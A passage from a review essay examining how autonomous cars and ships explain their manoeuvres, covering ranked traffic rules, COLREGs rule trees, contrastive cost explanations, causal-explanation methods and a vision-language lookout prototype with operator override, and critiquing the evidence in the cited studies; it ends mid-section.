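The ranking in the example is closer to the pragmatism of the driving experts Suryana and colleagues interviewed than to traffic law. Under it, the car would cross a solid line to pass a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, which Britain's exception for slow bicycles does not allow. A better design would use the list of exceptions to determine whether a crossing is lawful, and then rank "no unlawful crossing" above progress.

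Strict ranking can also make tiny differences decisive. Halder and colleagues describe two paths that violate the top rule by 3.005 and 3.006. The first wins, however badly it does on everything else. They therefore sort violations into bands and treat those within a band as equal. In the example, path c makes slightly more progress than path a, but both fall in the same band, so a wins by leaving the lane less. The choice of bands can therefore change the decision, so the log should include the bands. Collisions have only one band here, so if every path led to a collision, the planner would treat a scraped mirror and a head-on crash as equal and choose between them on progress.

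The planner finds paths by random sampling, and Halder and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of samples cannot guarantee finding the best one. The log can therefore show that the chosen path was the best the planner found, but it cannot show that no lawful alternative existed, as a defence of necessity may require.

This planner runs only if the ordinary one finds no path that satisfies every rule and a repair step also fails. Because the resulting path intentionally breaks a rule, Halder and colleagues want a remote safety operator or an automated checker to approve it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. The remote operator's role resembles that of Germany's technical supervisor, who could assess the scores before approving a path.

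Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks" that rank ethical rules, such as not harming pedestrians, above traffic law, and driving customs below it. A car could then report that it broke one rule to satisfy a higher one. Some rulebooks leave certain rules unranked against each other. Halder and colleagues point out that this can produce several paths, none better than the others, so someone still has to decide how to choose among them.

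### A tiered rule tree for ships

The COLREGs contain some priorities but no complete ranking. Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, propose one in a framework for the OCEANS 2025 conference. It has nine tiers, which the software works through in order. Tier 0 is imminent danger under Rule 2(b). The next tiers cover a ship's status, visibility, narrow channels and the type of encounter. Tier 5 resolves conflicts, mainly on the principle that a specific rule overrides a general one, and the last three tiers check the manoeuvre, signal it and log the rules that led to it. Verma and colleagues write the rules in the style of Prolog and apply them to three scenarios:

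| Scenario | Action | Rule set aside |
|---|---|---|
| A cargo ship constrained by its draught is in a narrow channel, and a ferry crosses from starboard | Keeps course and speed | Rule 15, which would make the cargo ship give way |
| A tanker crosses from starboard, with a fishing vessel to port and a shoal to starboard | Slows down substantially and turns slightly to starboard | None |
| A ship is overtaking in a narrow channel while another approaches from starboard | Stops overtaking, slows down and keeps to the starboard side | None |

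In the second and third scenarios, slowing down satisfies both duties, so the priorities between them hardly matter. The printed clauses also contain only duties and priorities. They don't derive the change of speed, which Verma and colleagues chose themselves under Rule 8(e). The slight turn in the second scenario is towards the shoal.

Only the first scenario involves setting a rule aside, and the legal basis for doing so is doubtful. Rule 18(d) requires most other vessels to avoid impeding a ship constrained by its draught, if circumstances allow. But under Rule 8(f)(iii), a ship that others must not impede "remains fully obliged to comply" with the steering rules once there is a risk of collision. The cargo ship therefore still has to give way under Rule 15, and the framework would log a chain of rules that ends in the wrong duty.

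Verma and colleagues cite Ever Smart v Alexandra 1 in support of several parts of the tree. Tier 5 gets an important point right by keeping the crossing rules in force until the approaching ship is on its final approach to the channel, as Briggs and Hamblen held. But the table of tiers also cites the judgment as affirming the priority of ships constrained by their draught, although neither of the two questions before the court was about draught.

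Another clause makes a ship entering a channel give way to a ship already in it, even where the crossing rules would make the entering ship stand on. Verma and colleagues call this the Ever Smart "reversal", but the court held that the narrow-channel rule takes over at that point, not that the ships swap give-way and stand-on roles. A case note by Daniel Jackson in MLAANZ's *Jebel Ali Collision Prompts Focus on Crossing Rules* (2021) concludes that the crossing rules should be set aside only where absolutely necessary. That conclusion fits poorly with a tree that ranks channel rules above the crossing rules and corrects the result later.

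The framework's terms for a ship that is crossing, entering or approaching a channel roughly match the three groups of approaching ships that the court distinguished. Quadrant Chambers, a set of barristers' chambers, summarises these as ships passing across the entrance, ships on their final approach and ships waiting to enter. In the scenarios, however, the researchers specify by hand which term applies to each ship. At sea, the software would have to work out from the track of a tanker moving at two knots whether the tanker was waiting or had begun its final approach.

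None of the scenarios reaches Tier 0, the only tier for real departures under Rule 2(b). Its position in the tree is also a problem because, if there is imminent danger, the software skips the other tiers and never works out which manoeuvre the ordinary rules required. The operator needs to know that manoeuvre to prove that the departure was necessary. The software should work out the ordinary manoeuvre first, predict its outcome, and apply Rule 2(b) only if that outcome is immediate danger.

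### "What if" queries on the bridge

In *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues built a Prolog system that advises the crew on board a ship. It takes AIS messages about nearby ships and derives facts such as "is on starboard of" and "is pass close to". It uses these facts to infer whether the encounter is head-on, crossing or overtaking, and recommends standing on or giving way. The user can read a one-sentence summary, a fuller explanation or the list of facts.

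The user can also explore "what if" scenarios and compare the encounter with typical examples. Both show how the advice would change in a different situation, for instance when a crossing would become a head-on encounter. This helps an officer who doubts the classification, but it doesn't compare two manoeuvres in the same situation, which a justification under Rule 2(b) must do.

El-Mihoub and colleagues tested the system on a standard set of encounters, which gave 101 pairs of ships with complete data. The result depended on how wide an angle counts as "ahead". The figure suggested in navigators' training is 10 degrees either side of the bow, while the creators of the test set used 5. El-Mihoub and colleagues tried angles from 4 to 12 degrees, and the system confirmed every encounter type at angles between 7.25 and 8.75 degrees. When the system had to infer the type itself, it got 99% right,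 or 100% after they allowed some overlap between sectors.

They describe this as full compliance with the COLREGs, but the test only checked whether the system named the type of encounter correctly. They also chose the angle using the same encounters they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new encounters could be lower. In the one error, the system could not classify the encounter as a crossing from the first ship's position because the second ship was ahead, but it was a crossing from the second ship's position. Two ships running the same software could therefore log different rules for the same encounter.

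The test also didn't cover the sentences the crew reads. The program prints these from templates, and the template for a crossing identifies the wrong ship as the one that must give way. A sample explanation elsewhere in the paper places the other ship to port, although the listed facts place it to starboard. The explanation can therefore be wrong even when the logic is right, so developers need to test both.

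Seventeen students with little experience of navigation tools also rated the explanations. Ten said they trusted the system less when it gave a recommendation without an explanation. Most types of explanation raised trust or made no difference, but counterfactual explanations, which showed different advice for similar situations, lowered it for some students. El-Mihoub and colleagues suggest that these students saw the different advice as inconsistent. An experienced officer might instead value knowing that the encounter is close to the boundary between two rules.

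### Objections and replies

Vague legal terms need thresholds. Chinese traffic law uses phrases such as "necessary safe distance", and *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing thresholds as a separate step in digitising that law. Defenders of logical rule systems can argue that any system that controls a car has such thresholds, and that in a rule system people can at least read and challenge them.

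The source of each number in a rule matters. Manas and colleagues describe researchers who took a following distance from German court practice, where the distance in metres should be half the speed in km/h. Others derived limits from hundreds of human lane changes, or allowed 5% over the speed limit to match how police enforce it. A court has reason to accept the following distance, but the lane-change limits reflect what drivers do and the 5% allowance reflects what the police overlook, so neither shows what the law permits.

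*Someone must choose the priorities.* Defenders answer that a ranking makes this choice public, whereas in a planner with weighted costs it is hidden among numbers that engineers adjust for each situation. A regulator could also set the order and require every manufacturer to follow it. This is the strongest argument for rankings, provided that lawyers check them against the law. Verma and colleagues expect their software to learn new rules from court decisions and re-rank them automatically. Given the errors in their reading of Ever Smart, a maritime lawyer should approve each change.

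*Perception errors carry over into the log.* The work on junctions, stop lines and the ship tree assumes that the sensor data are correct. If each of the four predicates at the solid line were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only 89% of the time, but the log would still list every one as true. If the camera mistook the solid line for a broken one, the rule would not apply and the car would store no entry.

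This design makes such errors easier to locate. An investigator who finds "broken line" in the log and a solid line in the image knows that perception failed, not the legal reasoning. But the investigator can make this comparison only if the car keeps images of every line crossing, including those it classified as ordinary.

Unforeseen hazards match no specific exception. A power cable lying across the lane, for example, is neither a stationary vehicle nor a slow bicycle. Britain's exceptions for avoiding an accident and for circumstances outside the driver's control might cover it, but they are so broad that applying them requires the judgement the list was supposed to replace. Ranked rules work better here because avoiding a collision comes first whatever the obstacle is, although the car still has to recognise the cable as an obstacle.

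If nothing matches, the car can stop and ask a person, which is a reasonable default behind a stalled van but works less well for a ship.

### What a few scripted scenarios can show

A small scripted scenario can show that the rules run, that they produce a single answer and that each step follows from the one before. It can also reveal a mistake, since one wrong answer proves that a rule needs changing. Because the rules are published, outsiders can find mistakes that the researchers missed.

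These results cannot show how often a system would be right in ordinary traffic. Even if the 101 pairs of ships had been a random sample and the researchers had not tuned the angle on them, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of almost 3%. Verma and colleagues work through their three scenarios on paper and leave simulations and trials for later. They write that the framework reproduces expert decisions, but they don't report asking any experts to solve the scenarios independently.

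Most of the tests also use situations in which an exception clearly applies or clearly doesn't. Cases in which it almost applies are harder. For the solid line, these would include a van whose driver has just got back in, a queue that looks like a breakdown, and an oncoming car doing 60 km/h. Researchers could ask traffic lawyers to judge a few hundred such cases without seeing the software's answers, then count how often the software allows a crossing that the lawyers would forbid.

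## Explanations drawn from planners and learned controllers

A system built on written rules can log which exception it applied. Many autonomous ships and cars instead choose a manoeuvre by adding up costs or running a neural network, which produces only numbers. Researchers have tried to derive reasons from these numbers by comparing the costs of two manoeuvres, looking inside the network, or changing the scene and checking whether the manoeuvre changes.

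### Why this manoeuvre and not that one

The ship planner that Jose and colleagues ran calculates seven costs for each candidate manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total, φ. Because φ is a plain sum, they can compare two manoeuvres cost by cost and build a contrastive explanation from the differences.

The software compares the chosen manoeuvre, τ*, with two alternatives. The first is to continue on the autopilot's route. The second is the candidate with the lowest total cost among those that share a feature a navigator might ask about, such as a turn to port, a turn to starboard or a lower speed. Jose and colleagues picked the feature for each encounter by hand.

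For each alternative τ′, the software finds the set of costs on which the chosen manoeuvre does better:

F_exp = {f : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′)}

The software picks the cost in this set with the largest difference, f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*). A raw cost means little to a navigator, so the software replaces it with a related quantity and inserts that into a sentence template. It gives the CPA for collision risk and the rule number for COLREGs compliance.

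Take the cargo ship that meets a coaster head-on with people in the water close on its starboard bow. The planner reverses the engines, and an officer asks why the ship did not turn to starboard. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Cost | Reverse engines (chosen) | Turn to starboard | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 12 | 90 | +78 |
| Compliance with the COLREGs | 30 | 0 | −30 |
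| Transition between manoeuvres | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation from the autopilot's speed | 25 | 0 | −25 |
| Deviation from the autopilot's course | 0 | 15 | +15 |
| Change from the previous speed | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Change from the previous course | 0 | 8 | +8 |
| Total | 77 | 113 | +36 |

The chosen manoeuvre scores better on three criteria, and the largest difference is in collision risk. The officer would therefore read something like "Reversing keeps the ship 250 metres from the people in the water, while turning to starboard would bring it within 60 metres."

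The software simulates the encounter forward in five-second steps until the planner first leaves the autopilot's route, then explains that future decision so that the supervisor has time to read the explanation. If the other ship turns in the meantime, the explanation may no longer apply.

### Four officers and a manoeuvre that breaks a rule

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four experienced officers who held, or had held, management-level certificates. Each officer watched videos of four encounters, half with one other ship and half with two. They could pause and rewind before accepting or declining the planner's proposal. The simulated vessel was an eight-metre boat capable of 34 knots. Its software had the exact positions of the other ships, which never changed course.

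The officers rated the explanations on six scales from 0 to 10. They rated them favourably for usefulness in supervision, for understanding the system's reasoning and for having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was enough to make a decision, and their answers about reacting quickly suggested added workload. One officer hardly read the explanation in the first encounter because the planned track made the reason obvious. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand.

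All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two encounters, and three accepted the proposal in the last. In the third encounter, where two ships approached head-on, only one officer accepted. The other three wanted to contact the other ships and take an alternative that breaks a COLREGs rule. One participant said the alternatives made it easier to accept the proposal in that encounter.

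The planner could not use the radio, and its cost function included no penalty for acting without an agreement, so no explanation based on that function could have answered the three officers' objection. The officers' preferred manoeuvre would also need its own justification under the international rules, even if the other ships agreed to it.

The study cannot show whether the explanations led to these decisions, because every officer saw them in every encounter. It also did not establish whether declining was the better choice. The officers' comments are more useful as design advice. Three officers wanted to select the alternative themselves, and participants suggested alternatives with a different CPA or a different time to reach it. One thought slowing down was rarely worth showing. Another expected explanations to matter more on large, heavy ships, where each choice has greater consequences,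 so testing on a nimble eight-metre boat may have understated their value.

### Stating what the manoeuvre gave up

The set F_exp contains only costs on which the chosen manoeuvre scores better than the alternative. The software can therefore cite the COLREGs when the chosen manoeuvre follows them better, but never when it follows them worse. In the example, the officer learns about the people in the water but not that reversing departs from Rule 14. That omission is harmless for an ordinary turn, but when a manoeuvre departs from the rules, it hides what the supervisor most needs to check and where a court would start.

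The formula is easy to extend. Let Δf = f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*), so that a positive value is a gain and a negative value is a loss. The extended explanation would report both sets:

Gains = {f : Δf > 0}

Losses = {f : Δf < 0}

The gains minus the losses equal φ(S, τ′) − φ(S, τ*), which is how much worse the alternative scored. In the example, the gains are 78 + 15 + 8 = 101 and the losses are 30 + 25 + 10 = 65, a margin of 36. To keep the message short, the software could report only the largest gain and the largest loss, but it should always report any loss on the COLREGs.

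Reporting both gains and losses also shows when the choice of a manoeuvre depended on more than one gain. Suppose a manoeuvre gains 30 on collision risk and 25 on course, and loses 45 on speed. The alternative would have won if either gain were removed, but the original method would mention only collision risk.

A regulator might also want to know how much weight the planner gives a rule. Reversing has a cost of 47 plus a penalty of 30 for breaching the COLREGs, while the starboard turn has a cost of 113. The planner therefore chooses reversing over the starboard turn as long as the penalty is below 113 − 47 = 66, which would still be true if the penalty were doubled.

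None of this amounts to a justification under Rule 2(b), because the total includes costs that the law ignores, such as a change from the previous speed. A justification needs a separate check on every candidate that follows the rules:

CPA(τ*) ≥ d, and CPA(τ) < d for every τ with a COLREGs cost of zero

CPA means the smallest predicted distance from any person or vessel, and d is the distance the designers consider safe. Suppose d is 200 metres and reversing would keep the ship 250 metres away. If the best rule-following turn would keep it only 60 metres away, the check succeeds. If a tighter rule-following turn at lower speed would have kept it 220 metres away, the departure was unnecessary, even though the planner ranked reversing best overall. The check covers only manoeuvres on the planner's list, so an expert could point to one the planner never considered.

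In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) tested explanations that include both gains and losses. Their robot crosses a building while trying to save time, avoid collisions and not disturb people. For each aim, the software looks for another route that does better. The robot then states what that route would improve, what it would worsen and that the improvement does not justify the losses. For example, it might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because the expected number of collisions is 0.4 higher. On a ship, the same search would find a manoeuvre that complies better with the COLREGs whenever one existed, without anyone selecting it by hand.

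Ninety-nine people judged whether the robot's route was the best one for a given set of priorities, which it was in half the scenarios. Explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8. The published coefficients imply that, for an average participant and question, the chance of recognising a good route rose from about 68% to 89%, and the chance of recognising a bad one from about 44% to 75%. This is good evidence for calibrated trust, because people became better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. However, participants were given the priorities as dollar amounts and could use a calculator, and an officer in a close encounter would not have time for such calculations.

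### A learned ship controller with a score for each ship

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated 340-metre ship to a waypoint among up to six other ships. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts according to the rewards that follow. The controller sets the rudder every five seconds, up to five degrees either way, and cannot change speed. It receives rewards for heading towards the waypoint and penalties when another ship enters a zone that extends about 2.2 km ahead, 1.1 km to starboard and 0.5 km to port and astern.

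This kind of controller has two parts. An *actor* network chooses the rudder angle, and a *critic* network estimates the future reward from each choice and is used to train the actor. A critic normally produces a single number, Q, which does not separate progress from danger. Yoshioka and Hashimoto split it into one critic for the waypoint and another that scores each ship separately:

Q = Q_waypoint + Σ Q_avoid(ship i)

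The waypoint critic receives only data about the waypoint, and each ship's score depends only on data about that ship. A lower score for a ship means the critic predicts more danger from it.

Each task's priority is its score for the chosen rudder angle minus its score for going straight. In one simulation, the priority of avoiding collisions rose when the ship turned right at 600 seconds. When the ship turned left at 750 seconds, that priority fell and the priority of the waypoint rose. This is a contrastive explanation because it compares the chosen turn with going straight. It keeps negative values, so it also shows which tasks would have scored higher if the ship had gone straight.

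The other measure comes from a version of the actor that gives each ship an attention weight, which is its share of the influence on the decision. Because the weights always add up to one, an overtaking vessel that posed little danger received almost all the attention after the controlled ship had avoided every collision. Yoshioka and Hashimoto conclude that attention alone does not show the controller's intention, so they multiply each ship's weight by its critic score. A dangerous ship can then count for more than a harmless one with a larger weight. With invented numbers, a harmless ship with a weight of 0.9 and a score of −0.1 gets −0.09, while a dangerous one with a weight of 0.1 and a score of −3 gets −0.3.

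In simulated encounters, the controller kept other ships out of its zone. The two measures both rose at about 600 seconds but followed different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. Either they measure different things or at least one of them is wrong, and Yoshioka and Hashimoto leave the evaluation to future work with experts. The researchers did not show the numbers to any seafarers, so the headline of Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) goes well beyond the evidence. In the same notice, Hashimoto says only that such explanations could earn maritime workers' trust. The researchers worked with the Japanese classification society ClassNK.

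A deeper problem is that the critic scores may not show what determined a particular turn, because the critic trains the actor but does not steer the ship. The scores describe what the actor learned to pursue. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that their reading of the scores may not exactly match the system's intentions.

Removing one ship from the input would directly test whether that ship affects the rudder angle. The paper describes methods that alter the input as too slow for real-time use, but its actor accepts any number of ships. With six ships nearby, removing each in turn would take only six extra calculations every five seconds.

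The reward also contains no term for the COLREGs, so the controller's numbers could show that a turn was meant to avoid a particular ship, but not that it broke a rule. The operator would need a separate rule checker to identify the departure before anyone could justify it.

### Approximate copies and fuzzy rules

Another approach is to fit a simpler model to the controller and explain that model instead. Jose and colleagues cite work by Gjærum and others, who used linear model trees to explain a docking controller trained by reinforcement learning. A linear model tree sorts situations with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the quay is less than 50 metres away, and fits a simple formula to the controller's behaviour in each group.

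Engineers can make a readable copy of a learned controller and measure how often the two agree. But high overall agreement is weak evidence that the copy is right about rare decisions. If the copy matches the controller 98% of the time and departures from the rules make up 1% of decisions, the copy could be wrong about every departure.

Jose and colleagues also cite a collision-avoidance system based on fuzzy rules. Fuzzy logic replaces sharp limits with degrees, so a ship 0.8 miles away might count as 70% "close" and 30% "medium". A rule such as "if the ship is close and approaching fast, turn hard to starboard" then affects the rudder in proportion to how fully its conditions are met. If these rules steer the ship themselves, a log of them explains its decisions faithfully, unlike a fitted copy. The designers still have to decide what "close" means, and a turn produced by eight partly active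 rules may be no easier to summarise than one produced by seven costs.

### Finding what caused a car's manoeuvre

Researchers often look for the causes of a car planner's decisions by changing the scene and running the planner again. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025), for example, compares one car's plans with and without another car overtaking. If the plan changes, the overtaking was a cause.

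Removing one object at a time can fail to identify a cause when there are several. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that wants to turn left but has to yield to two approaching vehicles. If the software removes either one, the car still has to wait for the other, so neither appears to matter. The paper's method therefore starts with an empty road, adds one object at a time and measures how far the planned path moves on average over the next five seconds. In tests with Autoware, an open-source driving system, a crossing vehicle that forced the car to slow down moved the path by 6.1 metres. A crossing vehicle that stopped and yielded did not move the path, although human annotators of an earlier dataset had marked such a vehicle as important.

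Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness, as the solid-line case shows. Suppose the car waits behind a stalled van because another car is coming the other way. This method would rate the oncoming car as irrelevant, even though it is the reason for the wait, because an oncoming car in its own lane would not change the plan on an otherwise empty road.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, define sufficient and necessary explanations and study a car with a neural controller that crashes on a track full of obstacles. A *sufficient* explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A *necessary* explanation is a set whose removal from the full scene prevents the crash. Both sets must be minimal, so that no smaller part of the set has the same effect.

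In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are sufficient for the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent it. Removing obstacles 1 and 3 together prevents it. Removing obstacle 6, which the car hits, would also prevent that crash, but an engineer would learn nothing useful from this, so the researchers do not allow it in their tests.

With 19 obstacles there are more than 500,000 possible sets, too many to simulate. The software first tries removing each of 50 random sets. It then gives each obstacle a responsibility score of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest set containing it whose removal prevented the crash. An obstacle whose removal alone prevents the crash scores 1, and one that must be removed along with one other scores 0.5. The software removes obstacles in order of their scores until the crash no longer happens, then puts back any whose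 removal made no difference.

Yaacov and colleagues tested this on 15 track designs in two simulators, with 100 crashes for each design. The search always needed fewer simulation runs on average than trying every set in order of size, but the saving varied widely: it needed 52 runs instead of 161 in one setting, and 324 instead of 340 in another. They then used the necessary explanations to find a similar scene in which the car does not crash. With 400 runs, this always succeeded in the simpler simulator. In the more realistic one it sometimes failed, but it succeeded more often than either a random search or an earlier method, DeCaF. The scenes it found were also closer to the original in almost every setting.

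Finding such a scene took from about 7 minutes to nearly half an hour, so the method suits investigators rather than supervising drivers. The experiments also used stationary obstacles, whereas an oncoming driver may react to what the car does. But an investigator could apply the same definitions to other outcomes, such as crossing a solid line. In that case, the van and the oncoming car together are sufficient to make the car wait, and without either one it would not wait. Calling the van "necessary" here means that the car would not have waited without it, not that a court would find a manoeuvre necessary.

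Passengers need explanations in sentences rather than as sets of obstacles. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that produces them. CEMA rewinds the scene to before a manoeuvre, simulates many ways the scene could have continued, and finds which actions by other drivers correlate with the manoeuvre. It also compares the average reward in simulations with and without the manoeuvre, and ranks the components of that reward by the size of the difference, whether positive or negative. It can therefore report that changing lanes saved time but reduced comfort. In a user study, people rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as explanations written by other people.

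A successor, AXIS, lets a language model query the simulator, for instance to see what would have happened if a vehicle had been absent or had turned. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Explanations written with the simulator scored between 8% and 18% higher for correctness than those written without it. However, the judge was another language model, and the paper reported the best explanation from up to ten rounds, selected partly by that same correctness score, which could by itself produce some of the improvement. For three of the five models, the explanations also made the judge worse at predicting the car's next action.

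### Testing whether the stated cause is the real one

Of these explanations, costs taken from the ship planner are the easiest to accept as faithful, because the planner uses them to choose its actions. To check whether an explanation of a neural network's decision is faithful, someone has to intervene on the network and observe the effect.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, warn that attention does not necessarily reveal the evidence behind a decision. They instead divide the images from a car's six cameras into small regions and score sets of regions with two tests. The planned path should stay almost the same when the planner receives only the selected regions, and change a lot when it receives only the rest. Both tests are needed because a patch of redundant background might pass one by accident.

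These maps can also help identify mistakes. Three measures of how narrowly the planner relied on parts of the images distinguished paths that would collide from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number and layout of visible objects reached only 0.55 to 0.64. These measures could help engineers choose which decisions to review, but they would give a supervising driver many false alarms. Blanking out part of an image also creates a picture unlike any in the planner's training data, so the path may change because the picture is strange rather than because something important is missing.

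A good test of whether a decision depends on a relevant object hides that object and, as a control, also hides an irrelevant one. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports this comparison for driving models that process both images and language. Hiding an irrelevant object changed the models' decisions about as much as hiding a relevant one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the relevant object was hidden.

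Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, show how a numerical explanation can look convincing without such a test. They trained a car planner with six driving rules covering collisions, lanes, speed, vehicle dynamics, comfort and progress. For each planned path, they calculate each rule's "pressure", which is how strongly a small change in the path would affect the violation of that rule. An additional network learns to estimate these pressures and adds no measurable delay, whereas the exact calculation nearly doubles planning time.

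The quick estimate named the same top rule as the exact calculation in about 71% of cases. Its pressures correlated only weakly, at about 0.2, with later risks of the matching kind. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the pressures shaped the path. Ye and colleagues leave intervention tests to future work.

The definition of pressure can also make departures harder to explain. Once the path satisfies a rule, both the violation and the pressure are close to zero. If the car leaves its lane and passes the stalled van with plenty of room, the collision pressure would be low and the lane pressure could be high. The display would then highlight the rule the car broke and omit the hazard it avoided, which is the reverse of the omission in Jose and colleagues' method.

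The cause of a decision may also lie in the driving program's training rather than in the scene. *D'BEAST* (2026) uses a log of the bad experiences from which the program learned. To explain why the program chose action A rather than B, the method searches for the smallest group of those experiences whose removal would stop the program from preferring A. It replays the whole training log for each group it tests. This could help a developer find out why a car pulls out too readily, but it requires the complete log.

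Suppose an investigator suspects that the car crossed the solid line because its penalty for delay had grown large. Removing the van would stop the crossing whether the cause was that penalty or a danger in waiting, so the investigator would also need to run the planner with the van present and the waiting time reset to zero. If the car then stays in its lane, the delay was a cause, even if the log records a different reason. This test is possible only if the company has kept the sensor data, the exact software version and internal values such as the accumulated delay.

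## Language models that choose a manoeuvre and state a reason

A planner's penalties and a controller's scores can explain a decision only in terms of what the software measures, mainly the positions and movements of objects. Some hazards depend on what an object means. A blue and white flag on a buoy, for example, means that divers are below. A collision avoidance system detects only a small stationary object and adds no penalty to a route that clears the buoy, even if a diver is about to surface on that route. On radar, a burning boat looks like any other stationary boat. In both cases, the planner's calculation gives no reason to change route, because it includes neither divers nor fire.

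A careful officer would keep well away from a diver flag or a hand-painted "keep out" sign, and the duty of good seamanship in Rule 2(a) of the COLREGs would presumably require it. Engineers could train a detector for diver flags, but they could not list every hazard or sign in advance.

Vision-language models take in images and text and write text. Developers train them on material from across the internet, so a model may connect the flag with divers even if no ship designer thought of it. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, present a prototype called Semantic Lookout. It uses such a model to choose a short, cautious manoeuvre between an alert and a remote operator taking over. They cite experiments on inland vessels in which operators could need more than 20 seconds to take over. They designed the system around the fallback and override provisions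 of the draft code for autonomous ships.

### From the alert to the operator's joystick

Semantic Lookout works in six steps:

1. A fast program compares what the camera sees with ordinary operation and raises an alert if the scene is unusual.
2. The system takes one image from the forward camera and marks every pixel as water or not water. It draws straight paths ahead of the boat and keeps those that stay on water, at least 40 pixels from anything else.
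3. It overlays up to 15 of these paths on the image as numbered options. Option 0 is to hold position.
4. The language model receives this image with instructions. It writes what it sees, what that implies and what to do, in at most 15 words each, then gives the number of a path and its confidence.
5. The boat follows that path at one knot. The software fixed the paths to real positions at the time of the alert, so a late answer still refers to the right stretch of water.
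6. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

The override blends two commands:

command = (1 − α) × autopilot + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick

When the operator first moves the joystick, α is 0, so the movement takes effect immediately at half strength. As α rises to 1, the joystick reaches full strength and the autopilot's share falls to zero.

If the model's answer is late or in the wrong format, or if no path passes the test in step 2, the boat holds position and notifies the operator. The model cannot create a route or change the voyage plan. But the path test covers only water and clearance, and the model's answer has no field for a rule. The system could therefore choose a path that breaks the COLREGs without recording the breach.

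### Forty harbour scenes

Christensen and colleagues tested about 20 combinations of model and setting on 40 images taken from a small research vessel in a sheltered harbour. Ten images showed a diver flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as "keep out". An image generator had added the fires and signs to real photographs.

GPT-5 first scored the written descriptions from 0 to 1, comparing each with a short description written by a person. Half the score was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for its implications and a quarter for the proposed action. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested. With high reasoning effort it scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds. With minimal effort it scored 0.83 in 7 seconds, and GPT-4.1 scored the same in under 6 seconds. As judge, GPT-5 was not told which company's model had written each answer, but it may still have favoured answers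 phrased like its own.

At least 11 people then marked every path they found acceptable in each scene and chose the best one. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them accepted it, and a scene could have up to three best paths. The table compares the top-scoring model, GPT-5 with low effort, with two simple defaults. GPT-5 chose by majority vote over three answers, which took about 16 seconds each. The last column comes from a simulation of the ten fire scenes.

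| Method | Acceptable path | Best path | Average change in distance from the fire after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Lookout | 68% | 48% | +3.5 m |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | 0 m |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | −2.9 m |

The model did better than both defaults, but its 68% score represents only 27 scenes, compared with 20 for the starboard path, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The researchers picked this model because it scored highest on these scenes, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones. In about a third of the scenes, it chose a path that too few people accepted.

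The fire result is modest too. At one knot a boat covers 31 metres in a minute, yet it moved only 3.5 metres farther from the fire on average, and more than half of the total gain came from a single scene. All the paths lead forward, so the boat could not back away from a fire ahead. Still, keeping its course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer to the fire.

The models almost always recognised fires, but 64% of the answers about diver flags and 30% of those about people in the water fell in the lowest-scoring quarter. Within that quarter, the average score was 0.16 for recognising the hazard and 0.33 for the proposed action. Models sometimes advised slowing down or keeping clear without recognising the diver flag. This matters for explanation because an operator reading the advice could easily assume that the system had recognised the flag.

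Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores probably understate what such a system could do now. The gap between how well models describe a scene and how well they choose a path may be harder to close.

### Five runs with operators ashore

The team also ran the whole chain five times on the water, with a diver flag as the hazard and an operator in a remote operations centre. In one run, the model reported a flag on a buoy to starboard, inferred that there might be divers and chose a path to the left of the buoy. The operator read this output, displayed beside a map, then took over and docked the boat.

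The researchers raised each alert by hand, so the runs show that the parts work together but don't test whether the system can detect a flag by itself. The model took about 30 seconds to answer. That is tolerable for a boat that starts at rest, as the design assumes, but a ship at 15 knots would travel about 230 metres in that time.

The operators thought aloud during the runs and answered questions afterwards. They needed the screen to always show who was in control, and they preferred short phrases to dense text. They kept looking back and forth between the map and the camera view, so they asked for the hazard's label, distance and bearing on the camera view. They would also have been more confident if they had known when the system last detected the hazard. This matters because the written reason is based on a single image and goes out of date as the boat moves.

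Christensen and colleagues hope that such a system will help one person supervise several vessels, but they tested it with only one vessel. In Veitch and colleagues' experiment, supervising several vessels lowered performance.

### Teaching a car to write reasons

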